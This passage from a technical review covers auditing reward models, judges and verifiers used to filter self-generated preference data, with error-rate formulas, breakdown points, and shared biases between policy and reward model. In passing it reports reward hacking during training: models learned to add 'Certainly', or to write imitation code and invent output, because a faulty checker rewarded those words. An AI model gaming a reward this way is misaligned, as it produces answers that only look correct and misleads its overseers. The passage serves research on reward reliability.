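Developers have used the size rule alongside a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a dataset with two kinds of pairs. In some, the answers come from two Qwen models, and the 32-billion-parameter model's answer is preferred over the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. In the others, a GPT model judged the answers. The developers noticed that the larger Qwen model's answers were longer, so the size rule also favoured length. A size rule's side effects depend on which two models a developer picks. In the data of Geng and colleagues, the smaller models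 wrote the longer answers, perhaps because they sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

### Results by task

| Study and learned filter | Training | Which did better | Transfer to self-generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues: outcome and process reward models | DPO | About equal in mathematics; adding an answer check to the process reward model helped one policy | High for mathematics with reference answers; the policy wrote all solutions, but the pairing methods differed |
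| Huang and colleagues: LLM judge and trained verifiers | Online reinforcement learning | Rule plus a learned second opinion beat the rule alone, but one trained verifier failed late in training | High for missed correct answers; low for exploitation in a first round of DPO |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*: two reward models and an LLM judge | DPO | Checklist for explicit constraints; Skywork reward model for general requests | High for instruction following; the policy wrote both responses, but a much larger model scored them |
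| Lyu and Rahmani: LLM judge | DPO | Rules gave fewer refusals of harmless prompts, with no detectable difference on toxic ones | Moderate; another model wrote the responses, and shared prompt attributes may explain most of the gain |
| Geng and colleagues: LLM judge | DPO | About equal on average; size rule better on AlpacaEval 2 | Low when one policy writes both answers, since the rule then has nothing to compare; moderate when a weaker sibling writes the rejected one |

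## Estimating label errors and their effect on training

A filter's error rates can change with the policy and the prompts, so a developer can't simply copy them from someone else's experiment. An audit measures them directly by comparing the filter's verdicts with gold labels, which come from a more trusted source such as careful human review. Two numbers summarise the result:

- φ (phi) is the share of good answers that the filter accepts.
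- ψ (psi) is the share of bad answers that it accepts.

A perfect filter has φ = 1 and ψ = 0, and a filter that ignores quality has φ = ψ. Raising a reward model's cut-off score lowers both rates.

### Drawing the sample

An audit should use the current policy's answers to the prompts that will supply the training pairs. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The audit therefore needs a stratified sample, which takes a set number of answers from each level of difficulty and each type of task.

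Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately also helps, because a strict rule makes so few false accepts that a simple random sample may contain hardly any. Each group then has to be weighted by its share of all answers. Suppose a reward model accepts 6,000 of 10,000 answers, and reviewers label 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones. They find 150 good answers in the accepted group and 25 in the rejected group. Dividing 150 by 175 gives a φ of 0.86, which is too low because rejected answers make up half the sample but only 40% of the full set. Scaling each group to its full size gives 4,500 good answers among the accepted and 500 among the rejected, so φ is 0.90. The same correction raises ψ from 0.22 to 0.30.

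An auditor estimating label errors learns less from eight answers to one prompt than from eight answers to different prompts. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, the standard correction for grouped samples implies that 800 answers, eight for each of 100 prompts, would give about as much information as 170 answers to separate prompts.

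Gold labels can be wrong too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, read 20 answers from an earlier study's dataset of supposedly wrong mathematical answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one reference answer, and a weak equivalence check had rejected other correct answers because of their format. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset with the help of GPT-5 models, then checked 100 of the models' judgements by hand and found no errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

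Other researchers had reported that online training on entirely wrong labels came within 5% of training on clean labels on MATH-500, a mathematics test. However, some of the answers labelled wrong were correct, and removing them widened the gap to 9%.

Answers that receive no verdict need a separate count, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer accepts none of them and its ψ would look perfect. Xin reports no error rate for such cases. Xin's audit also gives separate rates for each kind of notation. In its LaTeX setting, Math-Verify rejected almost none of 4,146 equivalent fractions but 37.5% of 634 equivalent sets.

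### Confidence intervals and the policy's error rate

Xin uses the Wilson interval, which remains reliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1. For an observed share q̂ among n answers, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat q + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If a filter accepts 90 of 100 randomly drawn good answers, φ is between 0.83 and 0.94. If it accepts 2 of 100 bad ones, ψ is between 0.01 and 0.07. The formula applies to simple random samples, so weighted samples need a method that accounts for the weights.

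The two rates also make it possible to estimate the policy's error rate p, the share of its answers that are bad, from a large set of unlabelled answers. If the filter accepts a share a of them, then

$$p = \frac{\varphi - a}{\varphi - \psi}.$$

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (φ = 0.90) and 30% of incorrect ones (ψ = 0.30), an acceptance rate of 60% means that half the answers are incorrect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting for these errors when using LLM judges, and uses the same two rates as an example. The judge's acceptance rate is higher than the share of correct answers when that share is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%.

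By their formula, estimating p to within ±5 percentage points would take about 640 gold labels in this case, half for good answers and half for bad ones. They suggest starting with about ten labels for each kind of answer, then collecting more for whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when φ and ψ are close. An error of 0.02 in the acceptance rate changes the estimate of p by about 0.03 if φ and ψ are 0.6 apart, but by 0.20 if they are 0.1 apart. The correction also assumes that φ and ψ are the same on the new answers as in the audit, which may not be true after the policy improves.

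### Precision, recall and agreement

Recall is another name for φ. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are good:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-p)\,\varphi}{(1-p)\,\varphi + p\,\psi}.$$

Precision depends on the policy as well as the filter. If the policy improves, precision rises even when φ and ψ stay the same, so a precision figure published for another policy can be misleading.

Gold labels are expensive, which makes it tempting to compare two filters with each other instead. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often they agree than chance would predict:

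$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C},$$

where A is the share of answers on which they agree and C is the share expected if each gave random verdicts at its usual acceptance rate. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For Franzone and colleagues' legal judges, whose agreement on faithfulness was 84.3% against 74.7% by chance, kappa is only 0.38.

Agreement between two filters doesn't show how accurate they are. Two copies of one reward model have a kappa of 1 even if 20% of their verdicts are wrong, while two fairly accurate filters can have a low kappa. Suppose a rule has φ = 0.70 and ψ = 0.02, a reward model has φ = 0.90 and ψ = 0.30, and their mistakes are unrelated. If half the answers are bad, the rule is right 84% of the time and the reward model 80%. They agree on 68% of answers, against 47% by chance, so kappa is 0.39.

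LLM judges often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes.

### The breakdown point

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how φ, ψ and p together determine whether training on filtered data succeeds. In their model, every input has a true label of 0 or 1. A generator supplies labels, of which a share p is wrong. The filter keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ, and a linear classifier trains on the labels that remain. The breakdown point is

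$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\varphi}.$$

With unlimited data, the classifier matches the best possible one if p is below p*. If p is above p*, it gets everything wrong.

The formula gives p*, the error rate before filtering at which half of the kept labels are wrong. The filter keeps correct labels at a rate of (1 − p)φ and wrong ones at a rate of pψ, and these rates are equal when p = p*. When p is below p*, most of the kept labels are correct, and with enough data the wrong ones average out. When p is above p*, most are wrong, and with only two possible labels the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. The threshold p* is 0.5 without a filter, because φ = ψ, and 1 with a perfect filter.

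The table applies this to the invented rule and reward model from the kappa example.

| | Rule | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted (φ) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Bad answers accepted (ψ) | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Breakdown point (p*) | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Answers kept when p = 0.5 | 36% | 60% |
| Errors among those kept | 3% | 25% |
| Answers kept when p = 0.8 | 16% | 42% |
| Errors among those kept | 10% | 57% |

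When p is 0.8, the reward model keeps 180 good and 240 bad answers out of every 1,000, which puts it past its breakdown point. The rule keeps 140 good and 16 bad. The rule keeps fewer good answers than the reward model at either error rate, but a developer can often make up for this by sampling more answers.

An audit may be too small to show which side of the breakdown point a filter is on. If each rate came from 100 gold labels, combining the ends of the Wilson intervals would put p* between 0.90 and 0.99 for the rule and between 0.68 and 0.81 for the reward model. A developer whose policy is wrong 75% of the time still wouldn't know whether the reward model was good enough.

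### What the theorem leaves out for preference pairs

The classifier in the theorem learns only from the labels the filter keeps, whereas DPO also learns from rejected answers. Suppose we draw each pair's chosen answer at random from the answers the filter accepts and its rejected answer at random from the rest.

| Filter and policy error rate | Good over bad | Bad over good | Both bad | Both good |
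|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, p = 0.5 | 74% | 1% | 2% | 23% |
| Reward model, p = 0.5 | 66% | 3% | 22% | 9% |
| Rule, p = 0.8 | 83% | 1% | 10% | 6% |
| Reward model, p = 0.8 | 41% | 2% | 55% | 1% |

Even past its breakdown point, the reward model produces 21 correctly ordered pairs for every reversed one. In general this ratio is

$$\frac{\varphi(1-\psi)}{\psi(1-\varphi)},$$

which does not depend on p. Correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones whenever φ is greater than ψ. A higher error rate mainly adds pairs of two bad answers, and their effect depends on which bad answers the filter prefers. The breakdown point is a more direct guide when training also imitates the chosen answers, as in the versions of DPO that Pang and colleagues and NVIDIA used.

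A similar condition applies to online reinforcement learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove in a simplified model with random errors that the policy improves if φ − ψ is positive and gets worse if it is negative. By this test both example filters would work, with differences of 0.68 and 0.60. If the difference is positive, errors in the model slow learning without changing the final result, but real runs have limited time. In the coding experiments in *Checking the Checkers*, the final score was 20.8 without errors. When φ − ψ was 0.3, it was 16.0 with mostly false rejects and 14.6 with mostly false accepts.

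Binary labels also make errors look more dangerous than they may be in text. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong results, so the correct one can be the most common even when most answers are wrong. When p is 0.8, 43% of the answers that the reward model keeps are correct. If the other 57% were spread evenly over five wrong results, each would account for 11%. But if the policy keeps making the same mistake, that wrong result can outnumber the correct one.

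The theorem assumes that examples are selected independently, so whether the filter keeps one example does not affect whether it keeps any other. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest violates this assumption, because how an answer is used depends on the other answers to the same prompt. With this pairing, it makes more sense to sample finished pairs and count how many fall into each column of the table above.

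Real datasets are also limited in size, and a neural network is not a linear classifier. In simulations with finite data, Feng and colleagues found that training with a weak filter worked best with about 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the theorem treats generated data as correct data with random label errors. Their own model is a linear regression in which the errors come from the generator, and its performance changes smoothly with the filter's quality, without a sharp threshold.

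Raising a reward model's cut-off may increase p*, but it also leaves less data. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show that even a filter that measures errors exactly can be too strict. When training updated only some of the parameters in their linear model, tightening the filter reduced prediction error at first and then increased it. A strict filter can also favour inputs the original model already handled well.

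### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues also tested the breakdown point outside the conditions of their theorem. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on 200,000 examples of computing the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and software can calculate them exactly, so gold labels are very easy to produce.

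Beam search, which builds several probable answers in parallel, produced 50 candidates per matrix. In 60.4% of cases, at least one candidate was within 1% of the correct answer. But the model's own probabilities often failed to identify an accurate candidate. The most probable one was within 1% in only 19.2% of cases, slightly fewer than the 20.2% the model achieved without beam search.

They then trained new models on the generator's answers, using a filter that kept every accurate answer (φ = 1) and a chosen fraction ψ of the inaccurate ones. Without filtering, even ten million examples, 50 times the generator's original training set, produced a model worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy.

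With ten million examples, the new model overtook the generator when p* was about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts, but the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80. At that p*, roughly two thirds of the kept answers would have been inaccurate, yet training on them still helped. One likely reason is that most errors were small, since 66.9% of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth. A slightly inaccurate eigenvalue still contains useful information, unlike a wrong binary label.

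Fine-tuning on a million examples from the 50-candidate search raised a separate model's accuracy at the 2% tolerance from 62% to 82.6%, but raised the accuracy of the model that generated them only from 66% to 74.1%.

The second task was news summarization, where no summary is simply right or wrong. Feng and colleagues measured quality with Rouge-1, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. They generalised the two rates to

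$$\varphi = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q s]}{1-p}, \qquad \psi = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-s)]}{p},$$

where s is the summary's score, q is 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 otherwise, and p is one minus the average score. The same formulas would work for human ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on an eighth of the human-written summaries, generated a summary of every article in the training set. The researchers then used different methods to select 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the generated summaries.

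| Selection method | Result after training on the selected summaries |
|---|---|
| Highest Rouge-1 score against the human summary | Best; the top 12.5% beat training on all the human summaries |
| Most probable according to the Llama 2 generator | Better than the generator |
| Most probable according to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model | About the same as random selection |

Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama 2, but was worse at selecting them. The estimated breakdown points correctly predicted which model would select better before any training. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn, while Llama 3's judgements were less closely related to what Llama 2 had written.

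The summarization result does not show that a policy is generally the best judge of its own answers, since self-selection failed on the eigenvalue task. The summarization filters also chose among summaries of different articles, so they changed which articles the model trained on. Choosing between two answers to the same prompt removes that effect. The result is still a good reason to measure φ and ψ for a stronger model before using it as a filter.

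### Random and systematic errors

Two filters with identical φ, ψ and p* can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose 30% of the policy's bad answers are long and confident. One reward model accepts a random 30% of all bad answers. Another accepts every long, confident bad answer and rejects the other bad ones, so both have a ψ of 0.30. For φ = 0.90 and p = 0.5, the table shows the ratio of each kind of answer's frequency among the chosen answers to its frequency among the rejected ones.

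| Kind of answer | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 6 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 0.29 | no limit, since it is never rejected |
| Other wrong answers | 0.29 | 0 |

The earlier formula for DPO's optimum raises these ratios to the 10th power when β is 0.1. Training would strongly favour correct answers if the errors were random, but if they were systematic, it would favour long, confident mistakes even more than correct answers.

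Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how different checker errors affect online reinforcement learning. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

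Accepting any answer that contained a particular word was much more harmful. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The model added "Certainly" to reasoning that was mostly sound, but when the word was "python", it wrote imitation code and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome of training depended mainly on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. The overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. When the researchers limited the accepted errors to one side, the checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at first, but training went worse, perhaps because the model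 learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

For a fixed set of DPO pairs, the evidence is less direct. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models to label answers from larger ones, and argue that such labels contain systematic errors, for example from faulty reasoning. Across four settings in mathematics, coding and instruction following, DPO on these labels brought little or no improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They also tested perfect labels in the mathematics setting, where DPO did help. This comparison shows that bad labels reduce the benefit of DPO, but it doesn't separate the effect of systematic errors from that of random ones. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found that random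 errors also do harm, with DPO's results worsening steadily as the share of flipped labels grew.

An audit can reveal systematic errors if reviewers also record features such as length, notation and tone. Suppose the reward model accepts 30 of 100 bad answers, so ψ is 0.30 overall. If 30 of the 100 are long and the reward model accepts 27 of those, ψ is 0.90 for long answers and about 0.04 for the others.

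## Testing whether the reward model shares the policy's biases

An audit that records the kind of mistake in each wrong answer can also show whether a reward model accepts the policy's habitual errors more often than its other errors. Suppose 40% of the policy's wrong answers contain one habitual error, such as adding a quantity that it should subtract. The reward model accepts 60% of these answers but only 10% of the other wrong ones. For 1,000 wrong answers, the counts are:

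| Kind of wrong answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual error | 240 | 160 |
| Other errors | 60 | 540 |
| All | 300 | 700 |

The false-accept rate ψ is 0.30, which looks no worse than in the earlier examples, but 80% of the accepted errors are habitual.

If the reward model accepts 90% of correct answers, the earlier formula gives 81 correctly ordered pairs for each reversed pair when the wrong answer contains one of the other errors, but only 6 when it contains the habitual error. On prompts where the policy wrote no correct answers, the labels do direct harm, because random pairing produces 13.5 pairs that rank the habitual error above another error for each pair that ranks it below.

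Some errors are hard for any grader to spot, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that the reward model shares the policy's bias. Using a different reward model can help with a shared bias, but it may not help with errors that every grader misses.

### How a bias comes to be shared

The policy and the reward model often start from the same pretrained model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. A developer with a Llama policy who picked one of those 30 at random had a 50% chance of picking a reward model from the same family.

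A policy and a reward model can also come to share biases through their training labels. Malik and colleagues trained some of their reward models on 270,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The answers came from many models, including Tulu 3 SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a later version of Tulu had been trained on the same pairs. Reward models trained on this data ranked Tulu answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. If GPT-4o tends to miss a certain error, both the policy and the reward model can learn to tolerate it from the same labels, even if they have different base models.

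The reward model shares the policy's biases most directly when the policy judges its own outputs, because a model that lacks the knowledge to avoid an error may also lack the knowledge to notice it. However, self-judging isn't always worse. In the summarization experiment described earlier, Llama 2 selected better training data from its own summaries than the stronger Llama 3 did.

Evidence from harder tasks is also mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well language models find errors in answers to difficult, open-ended mathematics questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own answers than in other models' answers. This could be self-preference, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find. Both models were more likely to accept a correct answer if they had written it.

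### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

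To measure the difference, the researchers used a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success", and communion words concern relationships, such as "friends". Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 negatively worded prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

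The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues used the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is the probability that Llama gives to it. The logarithmic part has the same form as the reward in the DPO derivation. The average in front keeps the comparison from being swamped by words that neither model would write. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

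Preference training reduced the inherited difference but often didn't remove it. The researchers trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed about the same. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the amount of data mattered more than its source. They estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

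That figure is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A separate pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. Skywork trained its newer reward model on far more data than these experiments used: 26 million pairs, selected from a dataset of 40 million.

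The study measured preferences between single words and did not train a policy on the resulting labels. The likely effect on self-generated pairs is a gradual shift in open-ended answers, which no answer check would catch because a preference for "Freedom" isn't an error. For example, if a user asks whether to take a job abroad, a Llama policy may tend to stress opportunity over family, and a Llama-based reward model may give the highest scores to the answers that do so most.

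### Rewards for a familiar style

Reward models can also favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this with the likelihood of an answer. For a language model m, the average log-probability per byte of answer y to prompt x is

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

Plain, common phrasing gets a high value from almost any model, so the researchers subtracted the median for a panel of other models:

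$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x).$$

If model m assigns an answer a log-probability of −0.50 per byte and the median for the other models is −0.60, the difference is 0.10, so the answer is more typical of m than of the others.

They calculated this for 4,800 answers written by 24 language models, using ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and compared the results with the scores from five reward models. The average size of the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 across the reward models, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, so a reward model can reward one model's style and penalise another's.

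One of the five reward models was an older one built on DeBERTa, which is outside the three families. Its average correlation was 0.10, about the same as for the others, so a shared base can't be the whole explanation. Fein and colleagues point out that answers from the three families are common in public preference datasets, so reward models may learn those families' styles from the training labels.

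A small correlation between answers' scores and their typicality can matter when a filter picks the extremes. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will be about half a standard deviation more typical than average. The lowest-scoring one will be about half a standard deviation less typical, so the two will differ by about one standard deviation.

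This calculation needs correlations among answers to the same prompt, but the study pooled answers to many prompts. Fein and colleagues warn, in their discussion of length bias, that a pooled statistic may not apply to selection within a prompt. The correlation could also partly reflect quality, because text typical of a strong model may be better.

The researchers could partly correct simpler biases. They found a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separated, for example, long answers from short ones, and subtracted it before computing the score. With 64 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem, correcting for length raised the accuracy of the top-scoring answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. They class sensitivity to model style among the biases that are hard to correct this way.

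### Judges and models that make similar mistakes

Models from different families can share a bias if they have learned to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of this similarity, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. CAPA compares the probabilities that two models give to the options of multiple-choice questions.

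The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{i} p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i).$$

D is the set of questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to option oᵢ. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure also needs the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

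$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{k_x-1}.$$

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and kₓ is the number of options for question x. CAPA then has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.6 on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree 41% of the time. If these two agree 60% of the time, their CAPA is 0.32. Two models that are always wrong but never choose the same wrong option have a CAPA of −0.5. They would look identical on a measure that only recorded whether each answer was right.

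Goel and colleagues compared nine LLM judges with 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered each question twice, once in multiple-choice form, which gave the CAPA values, and once in free text. The judges marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

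Across the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge, measured by CAPA, and the share of its answers the judge accepted averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained much of this, since better models both resemble strong judges more and deserve higher marks. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, and it remained statistically significant for all nine judges. These are overall acceptance rates, which don't separate false accepts from correct ones, and the judges were not trained reward models.

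In a second experiment, small models labelled data for 15 language tasks, and larger models trained on those labels. The larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from those of the model that supplied the labels. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on classification tasks rather than DPO, but it suggests that a model learns less from labels that repeat its own mistakes.

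Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that a large model from another family shared only 9.6% of a smaller model's consistent errors, because an overlap can be small and still exceed chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a strong reward model from another family will make errors independent of the policy's.

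### When a reward model from another lineage did worse

Taken alone, these studies suggest choosing a reward model as unlike the policy as possible, but the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues seems to support the opposite choice. Their policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows 14 of their 17 reward models, leaving out three poor ones that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preference labels.

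| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on data that included the Tulu pairs | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork pairs | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't close the gap. Yet they were the best at picking one of 16 answers from the same policy.

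The two lineages, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training. The researchers used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, because mixing tokenizers is hard to implement in PPO. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reward model with a different pretrained base would do worse.

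*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports online training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several reward models from different model families. They include two from Skywork, one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the other on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Test | Before training | Llama-based reward model | Gemma-based reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
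| AlpacaEval | 23.7 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| WildBench | −0.9 | 20.8 | 19.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.3 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| FollowBench | 89.7 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

The two gave almost the same results. The Gemma-based model's larger size might have hidden some of the harm from the mismatch, but the large drop in the Tulu experiment clearly doesn't happen in every case.

A reward model may be most accurate on answers like those in its training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses what happens when a reward model learns from one policy's answers and the policy then changes. Because no reward model captures human preferences perfectly, training finds the best approximation for the original answers. That approximation is generally not the best one for the new answers, even with unlimited data.

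Their correction retrains the reward model on the old pairs but gives each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the new policy is twice as likely to write the chosen answer and 1.5 times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts three times as much. This reweighting needs no new answers or labels. In experiments on summarization and chatbot answers, Ackermann and colleagues obtained better policies this way than with standard PPO or DPO.

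Distribution match can explain why the Tulu-based reward models did worse in PPO when they trained only on Skywork pairs, since they lost the data containing the policy's own answers. It doesn't explain the Llama-based results as easily. Like several of the successful reward models, one of the three Llama-based ones trained only on the Tulu pairs, but the policy still reached only 56.4.

**Style familiarity.** Malik and colleagues used their reward models to rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. On average, each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model or lineage higher than the other groups did, regardless of its preference training data. The effect was small but statistically significant. Fein and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain the PPO results. A Llama-based reward model might reward the policy for writing more like Llama Instruct, which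 could raise the reward without improving the answers. A Tulu-based one would reward this change less, because the policy already writes like Tulu. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Under either explanation, best-of-N selection would suffer less damage than PPO. All 16 answers come from the same unchanged policy, so their styles are similar and the policy can't drift away from the answers the reward model judges accurately. Picking the best of 16 can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely, while PPO can keep increasing its probability with every update.

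Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare answers hardly matter in online training, but their proof requires those answers to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. A flaw that is harmless in a single round of selection may therefore matter in a long PPO run. A habitual error is a concern even in the first updates, because common answers gain or lose probability faster than rare ones.

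Best-of-N is the more relevant comparison for offline filtering, and the reward models from the other lineage did better on it. When trained only on the Tulu pairs, the Llama-based reward model scored 54.7, while the Tulu-based ones reached at most 53.6. When trained on both datasets, the Llama-based ones scored 55.7 and 56.4, while the Tulu-based ones scored 51.7 to 53.8. The advantage may reflect more accurate scoring rather than independence from the policy. Best-of-N also leaves out the DPO training that follows selection, and Malik and colleagues didn't measure how often their reward models accepted the policy's habitual errors.

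### Comparing acceptance of matched errors

A developer can measure shared biases directly by comparing how often the filter accepts wrong answers from the policy and from several other models. The answers should be to the same prompts and matched for length and difficulty as far as possible, with gold labels confirming that the policy's answers are wrong. If the filter has no cut-off score, a wrong answer can count as accepted when it outranks a correct answer to the same prompt.

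A second reward model from another family helps separate shared bias from errors that are hard for anyone to catch. In this made-up example, reward model A has the same base model as the policy, and reward model B has a different one.

| | Accepts the policy's errors | Accepts other models' errors | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 42% | 25% | 2.17 |
| Reward model B | 30% | 24% | 1.36 |

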